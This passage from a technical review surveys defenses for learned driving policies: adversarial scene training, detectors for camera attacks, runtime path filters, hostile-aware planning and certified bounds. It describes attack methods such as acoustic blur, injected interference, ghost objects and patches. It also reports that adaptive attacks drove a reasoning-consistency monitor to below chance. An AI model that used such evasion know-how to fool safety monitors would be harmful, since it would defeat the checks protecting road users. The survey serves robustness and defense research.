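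The table shows crash rates in MetaDrive on recorded Waymo scenes, averaged over six reinforcement learning algorithms. The columns give the training traffic and the rows give the test traffic.

| Test traffic | Recorded | CAT | ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20.9% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
| CAT's attacks | 36.8% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| ADV-0's attacks | 37.4% | 33.2% | 28.9% |
| SAGE's attacks | 33.9% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
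| Rule-based attacks | 31.0% | 26.1% | 21.7% |

ADV-0 did best in every row, including against SAGE and the rule-based attacker, neither of which it trained on. But its agents still crashed in more than a quarter of the scenes when attacked by CAT, SAGE or ADV-0 itself. Some of those crashes may have been unavoidable, since ADV-0 does not explicitly check that the agent could escape.

The paper also derives a lower bound on the agent's reward in real traffic:

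$$J(\pi,P_{real})\ \ge\ J(\pi,P_{adv})-\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,[D_{KL}]}$$

$V_{max}$ is the largest possible value of a state, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the trained attacker has moved from ordinary traffic. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the subtracted term is about $140\,V_{max}\sqrt{D_{KL}}$, which exceeds $V_{max}$ unless $D_{KL}$ is below about 0.00005. The bound therefore gives a reason to keep the attacker realistic but guarantees very little.

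### Choosing scenes that the policy can learn from

When every possible action in a scene ends in a crash, the agent gets the same penalty whatever it does and can't learn which action is better. It may learn only that being near other cars is bad, and drive too cautiously everywhere. Mei and colleagues designed AlignADV to avoid such scenes.

A rule-based expert drives the ego vehicle in the simulator against each path proposed for the hostile car. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes enough of the route. The program then fine-tunes the path generator to prefer solvable paths. If the expert fails on every path in a scene, the generator learns to prefer paths on which the expert got farther.

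As in KING, the expert has information that a real driver would not have, so the agent may be unable to solve some scenes that count as solvable.

AlignADV also trains the agent more often on scenes where a second network predicts a low chance of success. With this prediction, the program doesn't have to simulate the whole drive. The network's inputs include a "behavioral fingerprint", a list of the steering and acceleration commands that the agent gives in a fixed set of test situations, some typical and some close to a collision. They also include the agent's responses to moments from earlier drives through the scene, and estimates by the agent and two expert policies of how good those responses are.

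Mei and colleagues report up to 40.6% fewer training steps than a baseline, with fewer collisions and higher route completion in both normal and hostile traffic. This count presumably excludes the preparation, which requires expert drives, fine-tuning the generator and training the prediction network.

### Attacking a copy of the planner

CAT, ADV-0 and AlignADV train agents in simulators that provide the positions of other cars. Planners that use cameras need images, which are slow to generate. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) do most of the search for safety-critical scenes without generating images.

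They first examined how DiffusionDrive crashes in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark with rendered collision scenarios. In 95.9% of its collisions, the planner had detected the other vehicle, so the failure was in planning. But the criterion is lenient, since a vehicle counted as detected if the planner detected it in half of the cases within the measured range.

The group therefore copied the planning part of the network, $f_{head}$, froze it and placed a small trained adapter $A$ in front of it:

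$$\hat\pi(b)=f_{head}\big(A(b)\big)$$

The input $b$ lists the true positions of vehicles and lanes, replacing images. The adapter has 0.83 million parameters, compared with 92.1 million in DiffusionDrive. The adapter learns to reproduce the features that the real perception module would supply and the path that the real planner would choose. Gradients can then pass from the planned path back to the movements of a hostile car without a video renderer.

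The method then works as follows:

1. **Attack.** The program optimizes the hostile car's steering and acceleration to bring it close to the path that the copy plans. The copy replans as the car moves. To avoid finding the same crash repeatedly, the program sorts attacks into a grid of 25 cells by approach angle and timing, and keeps the closest approach in each cell.
2. **Escape.** With the hostile car's path fixed, a second search looks for ways in which the ego vehicle could escape. If no path clears the hostile car by 4 m after a reaction delay of one second, the program discards the scene. This happened to 15% of the attacks.
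3. **Retraining.** A video generator renders 50 of the remaining scenes, and the group fine-tunes the planning part on them, mixed with ordinary nuScenes driving. The escape with the most clearance serves as the correct answer.

DiffusionDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 37.5% to 19.2%, and SparseDrive's fell from 28.0% to 12.2%. These are large improvements from 50 scenes. The escape test is stricter than the checks used in KING and Challenger, because it allows for a reaction time and doesn't require the recorded path to be safe.

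The decision to retrain only the planning part fits a result from MA²T. Zhang and colleagues found that freezing UniAD's tracking module during training hardly hurt planning under attack, while freezing the planning module clearly made it worse.

### Costs in normal driving and computing time

Without an attack, MA²T raised planning error by 19% for UniAD and 48% for VAD. The reinforcement-learned agents lost speed. CARRL's agent averaged 10.98 m/s without an attack, 15% slower than PPO, although both completed every drive. IGCARL's agent was about 4% slower than the fastest alternative.

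The consistency constraints probably contribute to this caution. They discourage the agent from reacting strongly to small changes in its observations, but some small changes reflect real events, such as the car ahead starting to brake. An agent that has to ignore such a signal is safer if it drives slowly.

In a test with attacks at every step, CARRL had a 26.83% lower collision rate than a version trained on constant attacks, but also a 6.5% lower success rate. More of its drives must therefore have ended without crashing or arriving.

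Training on hostile traffic doesn't always make agents drive worse in ordinary traffic. ADV-0's agents completed 74.2% of the route in recorded traffic, compared with 69.2% for agents trained only on such traffic. A hostile car is still a real situation with a correct response, whereas noise makes the input less reliable. The baseline agents also crashed in a fifth of the ordinary scenes, so they had a lot of room to improve. After fine-tuning with ADV-0, the planners PlanTF and SMART crashed less often but drove less efficiently.

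Training against noise takes the most computation. Every PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the whole network, so using five steps takes about six times as much computation per training batch. One epoch of MA²T on UniAD took a day. If all eight of the group's graphics cards were busy throughout, the three epochs used about 576 GPU-hours. A fourth and fifth epoch lowered the error under attack only from 1.72 to 1.68 m. Seyam and colleagues needed about 30 GPU-hours to search for attacks and 70 to render the scenes for each planner. They estimate that a search with the real planner would have taken about 4,300 GPU-hours.

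### Unfamiliar attacks and attackers who know the defense

Adversarial training can fail even against the attack it uses. UniAD's planning error under PGD noise was 1.56 m without adversarial training and 1.70 m after training on the same type of noise, which was limited in its total change to the image rather than its change to each pixel.

Protection also transfers poorly between planners. When Seyam and colleagues fine-tuned DiffusionDrive on scenes made for SparseDrive, its collision rate fell by 6.7 percentage points instead of 18.3. A carmaker would probably have to generate new scenes for every major version of its planner.

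The best test against an informed attacker is the one for MA²T. Zhang and colleagues designed three attacks that inject noise at the same places as the training does. One raises the total loss, one raises the loss of the nearest task at each place, and one aims all the noise at planning. The planning attack was the strongest. MA²T reduced UniAD's error under it by 3.49 m, or 58%, which implies a fall from about 6.0 to 2.5 m. The remaining error is still more than twice UniAD's error without an attack. The attacks also used only five steps, as many as the training did, and a patient attacker would use more.

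In the tests of IGCARL and CARRL, the attacker can use the gradients of the agent it faces. But neither paper describes training a new attacker against the finished agent to look for weaknesses that the attacker used in training missed.

ADV-0's evaluation includes a partial test of this kind. When a path generator fine-tuned to harm the agent replaced a fixed one, reward fell by 2.5% for ADV-0's own agent and by 4.9% for an agent trained only against the fixed generator. Both generators choose paths for another car, so the test doesn't show how an agent would cope with false observations.

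Seyam and colleagues test their planners on NeuroNCAP, Challenger and ordinary nuScenes driving, whose scenes don't adapt to the retrained planner. Copying the planning part of the retrained network and repeating the search would show whether retraining removed the weakness or only moved it. This would take about 30 GPU-hours per planner.

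## Detection and safety checks while driving

Run-time defenses leave the policy's weights unchanged, so they do not require retraining. They inspect the camera images, test the planned path before the car drives it, or make the planner allow for hostile road users.

### Blur, interference and ghost objects

In *AD$^2$*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two CARLA agents, TransFuser and InterFuser, against attacks before building a detector. Both agents combine cameras with other sensors, and the attacks changed only the camera images. The attacker could not query the agents or use their weights.

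- **Acoustic blur (Poltergeist).** Sound waves disturb the motion sensors of the camera's image stabilizer, which then corrects for shaking that isn't happening and blurs the picture.
- **Electromagnetic interference (ESIA).** A signal injected into the camera's circuits leaves colored strips in the image.
- **Ghost objects (SNAL).** The attacker adds faint traces of objects, taken from data collected earlier, so that object detectors report things that aren't there. Each pixel changes by at most 4 or 8 brightness levels.

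The group simulated the sound and the interference in software, without a loudspeaker or antenna. The agents drove one 1,130 m route in dense traffic at 20 frames per second. CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Without an attack, TransFuser scored 100 and InterFuser 74.2. The table gives the scores under attack, with the stronger version of the ghost objects and the interference.

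| Attack | TransFuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | InterFuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.13 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference | 0.26 | 100 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

The advertised drop of up to 99% comes from continuous attacks on TransFuser. Under constant blur, TransFuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route. Attacking every 11th frame, or about twice per second, still lowered its score by 40 to 78 points.

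Many of the smaller differences are probably noise. InterFuser scored 74.2 without an attack because it made unnecessary stops and ran out of time, yet it scored 100 with interference on every 11th frame. Interference is unlikely to have improved its driving. The group apparently ran each setting once, so only the largest drops are reliable evidence.

Sahu and colleagues credit InterFuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which limits the car's commands. But the controller relies on a map of surrounding objects that the same network predicts. Under continuous blur, InterFuser still had two collisions and covered only 9% of the route.

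### How AD² detects an attack

The AD² detector runs beside the driving agent and doesn't need its internal signals. It receives the current and previous images from the left, center and right cameras:

1. A small convolutional network compresses each image into 64 numbers.
2. One transformer block compares the three cameras, whose views overlap.
3. A second block compares the two moments in time.
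4. A final layer labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks.

The detector AD² was trained on 11,210 pairs of consecutive frames and tested on 4,450 pairs from a different route. It classified every test pair correctly, while CyberDet, an existing detector, reached 98.1%. AD² has 1.1 million parameters and CyberDet has 23.5 million. On a workstation graphics card, AD² takes 0.16 milliseconds per decision and CyberDet takes 0.26, both negligible compared with the 50 milliseconds between frames.

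The detector got its perfect score on the same three attacks it was trained on. Some test pairs also contained two attacked moments in a row, so there was no change from clean to attacked images to detect. The detector may therefore be recognizing visible traces of these attacks more than a general loss of consistency, and it could miss an unfamiliar attack.

The test of AD² is also too small to show that false alarms are rare enough for driving. AD² raised none on 1,780 normal pairs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.17%, which at 20 frames per second would mean a false alarm every 30 seconds.

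Nobody has tested AD² against an attacker who knows about it. Sahu and colleagues argue that such an attacker would need extremely precise sound or electromagnetic signals. That is reasonable for the two hardware attacks, but not for digital image edits, where the attacker can control every pixel.

### What the car should do after an alarm

Requiring three alarms in a row would remove most isolated false alarms but miss any attack that targets only every 4th or 11th frame. Requiring three alarms within two seconds would catch those attacks, but a car at 15 m/s travels 30 m in that time.

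Sahu and colleagues suggest, as future work, switching to a backup controller with a precomputed action such as parking safely. They tested the detector only on recorded images, so it is unknown whether it would have prevented any of the collisions. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, warns that a planner may not have enough time to find a safe path even after a monitor detects the failure. A backup that steers by the attacked images would help little, but one that uses lidar could at least brake for obstacles. Stopping in a highway lane is also dangerous, and an attacker who only wants to stop the car could do so by triggering the alarm.

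Another option is to repair the network's internal signals and let the policy keep running. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tried this on VLA models that control robot arms. They found an internal feature that activates when an adversarial patch is in view, and suppressed it only when a simple classifier detected the patch. The classifier caught 82 to 85% of patch appearances, with false alarms in under 1% of steps without a patch. With ten patch appearances per run, one model's success rate rose from 26.0% to 32.4%, still far below its 54.4% without an attack. Perfect detection gave 29.2%, so better detection alone would not close the gap. Suppressing the feature constantly cut success without an attack to 35.2%.

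### Detectors for vision-language driving models

In *NutVLM*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a detector for vision-language driving models. A network reconstructs the image block by block, and large reconstruction errors suggest an attack. If the errors cluster in one area, the program treats that area as a patch and covers it in gray. If they are spread out, it assumes there is noise across the whole image and may add words to the model's instruction, using CLIP to choose words that make the instruction better match the scene.

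On driving videos altered by CAD, the black-box attack on such models, the detector correctly sorted 71.9% of inputs into clean, patched and noisy, compared with 48.4% for the original detector it was built on. The effect on Dolphins' answers was small. Under the strongest noise, its score rose from 40.86 to 41.74, but it also rose from 45.03 to 46.83 without an attack, so part of the gain doesn't come from countering the attack. Against patches, GPT-4o mini's average rating of its answers rose from 52.48 to 56.31. The 4.89% improvement in the abstract appears to be the sum of the average gains against noise (1.06) and patches (3.83), which come from different tests and measures. All of these tests used question answering, so they don't show whether a car would drive more safely.

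*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) presents a monitor that checks a driving VLA's path against its stated plan, and *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports how a similar monitor performed against attackers who adapt to it. The monitor's score is the probability that it rates an attacked input as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.996 when the attacker swapped the names of objects, but only between 0.55 and 0.69 for noise computed on the images. It scored 0.493 against an adaptive attack designed to be stealthy and 0.259 against another adaptive attack, whose inputs usually looked more consistent than clean ones.

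### Testing the planned path

Attacks that escape detection may still produce a visibly dangerous path. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one that takes over when safety is at risk. The learned policy acts as the high-performance controller and drives most of the time. The four planners that Bouzidi and colleagues attacked have no such safeguard.

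A filter can test whether the tires could follow the path, whether the path stays on the road and whether it comes too close to anything. Vehicle dynamics alone are a weak test, because a smooth path into the back of a truck is easy to drive. The distance test matters more. One widely used version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping safe distances. For a car following another, the minimum gap is

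$$d_{min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}$$

The rear car, at speed $v_r$, may accelerate at $a$ during its reaction time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_{min}$ or harder. The front car, at speed $v_f$, brakes at up to $b_{max}$. If both drive at 15 m/s, with $\rho=0.5$ s, $a=2$ m/s², $b_{min}=4$ m/s² and $b_{max}=8$ m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 25.7 m.

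The rule depends on an accurate measurement of the gap. In the Lexus test of openpilot, a digital patch shifted the estimated distance to the car ahead by 16.2 m on average. An error of that size can make a real gap of 20 m look like 36 m, and the filter would approve a path it should reject. If the filter measures the gap with lidar or radar instead, the patch does not affect the check.

An independent check therefore needs a separate sensor, or at least a separate way of processing the data. The filter in *ROSE-Drive* (2026) checks the proposed motion against tracked objects and the space that lidar shows to be occupied. A lidar point in the car's path can justify braking even if no network recognizes the object. The filter corrects only the car's speed, so it can't correct the path if a patch steers the car into an empty oncoming lane. Detecting that error requires a map or a position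 signal, such as the one used in TCP's GPS rule.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) tries to correct missed and falsely detected objects before its rule-based check scores the planned path. If the score is too low, the system rejects the path and a recovery planner proposes alternatives, which must pass the same check. A vision-language model helps assess the scene. If that model processes the same camera images as the planner, one patch might mislead both, since patches made for one driving model often worked on others.

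A system can also use the network's uncertainty about its predictions. In the Dirty Road attack, openpilot's confidence in the lane lines fell before the car reached the patch. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) estimated this uncertainty and adapted planning and control to it. They report an improvement of 55 to 90% over the original openpilot on a public dataset and in a simulator. The method depends on the attack lowering the network's confidence, and an attacker could add a term to the patch's objective that keeps confidence high.

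### Planning for road users who break the rules

A car whose cameras work perfectly can still hit a pedestrian who runs into the road. Prediction models learn mainly from normal behavior and underestimate how often this happens. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, Zhao and Soatto (2025) therefore evaluate each candidate path against both normal and hostile predictions.

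Their method, MAD, uses a diffusion model trained on about 160,000 driving scenes. For normal predictions, the model runs as usual. For hostile ones, the program pulls the closest road user toward the candidate path at every step of the generation. (The published formula has the sign that would push the road user away, presumably a misprint.) The expected cost of a path is then

$$(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{normal}[c]+w\,\mathbb{E}_{hostile}[c]$$

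With $w=0.8$, the planner samples two normal and eight hostile predictions for each path.

Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 1 to a collision and 0 to any other outcome. A pedestrian is walking slowly toward the lane, and the car can either pass first or brake. In eight of the planner's ten predictions, the pedestrian is hostile and hits the car either way. In the two normal predictions, passing is safe, but braking leaves the car in the pedestrian's path. The average penalty is 0.8 for passing and 1.0 for braking, so the car passes. A planner that considers only the worst case gives both options a penalty of 1 and has no basis for choosing.

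Zhao and Soatto added MAD to PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, and tested it in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded driving. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the overall score also includes jaywalking scenes with extra traffic.

| Planner considers | Fast pedestrian | Slow pedestrian | Car running a red light | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed of others | 53.3 | 82.8 | 64.3 | 66.2 |
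| Average of normal predictions | 59.2 | 100 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| Worst half of normal predictions | 68.3 | 100 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Worst normal prediction | 91.9 | 49.0 | 86.5 | 79.4 |
| Normal and hostile predictions (MAD) | 74.2 | 100 | 87.2 | 86.6 |

MAD had the best overall score, 3.1 points ahead of the next method. But it only tied for first in the red-light scenes, and the worst-case planner was much safer than MAD when the pedestrian was fast. In the jaywalking scenes with a single pedestrian, MAD scored 87.1 with $w$ set to 0.6 or 0.8, but 62.1 when it used only hostile predictions.

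The pedestrians and the red-light runner follow preset movements and don't search for weaknesses in the planner. MAD also starts from a list of road users, so if a patch hides a pedestrian from the perception system, MAD can't predict that pedestrian's movement. Nobody has yet tested MAD with an end-to-end policy, although it could in principle rank the candidate paths that such a policy proposes.

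### Guaranteed bounds on the output

Detectors and filters can fail against attacks their designers didn't foresee. A certified method proves that no input change within a stated size can move the output beyond a stated limit. According to the review *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most public work on end-to-end driving improves benchmark results without providing such guarantees.

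Randomized smoothing is the most common approach. The program adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each copy and takes the median output. If the noise has standard deviation $v$ and the attacker's change has total size $\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon$, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original outputs:

$$\Phi(-\epsilon/v)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi(\epsilon/v)$$

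For $\epsilon=v$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. The car has to run the network many times for every decision.

*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applies smoothing to a network that estimates road friction from a camera image. This produces a range of friction values, which a controller uses to set a safe speed and keep the car stable for any value in the range. On CARLA images, an attack raised the paper's measure of instability from 0 to 200, and smoothing reduced it to 6.4 in the best setting. The network estimates only friction, and a conventional controller steers the car.

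The certified changes have a total size of only about 0.6 to 2.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.73, and turning two is 2.45. The guarantee therefore covers at most one such pixel, while a patch changes thousands of pixels.

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) and *TrajRS* (2026) use smoothing to bound predictions of where pedestrians will walk, but neither covers the car's own planned path.

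Formal verification calculates bounds on a network's output layer by layer. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) defines verification problems for DAVE-2 and for DroNet, a small network for drones. In the ten steering problems for DroNet, each pixel may change by at most 2, and the steering angle must stay within 10 degrees of the original. If this is the angle of a car's steering wheel, 10 degrees turns the front wheels by about 0.7 degrees. If that error persisted, a car at 15 m/s would reach the edge of its lane in about 1.4 seconds, so even a proven bound can be too loose to keep the car in its lane.

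Verifying a controller over every pixel separately becomes computationally demanding as images and networks grow. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents SEVIN, which represents images with a short code and verifies the controller over ranges of that code, making the input about 600 times smaller. The guarantee covers only images that the code can represent, which may exclude those with adversarial patterns.

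*Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) connects the bound on steering changes to the car's position on the road. At every eighth control step along a CARLA lap, its verifier calculates how far a weather condition of any strength, from clear to full, can shift the steering. It compares the result with the steady steering error that would use up the car's safety margin. The weather varies along a single scale, while an attacker can freely choose all 7,500 color values in a patch of 50 by 50 pixels. Certified defenses against patches exist for image classifiers, but none of these steering and control methods has been shown to bound the effect of a patch.
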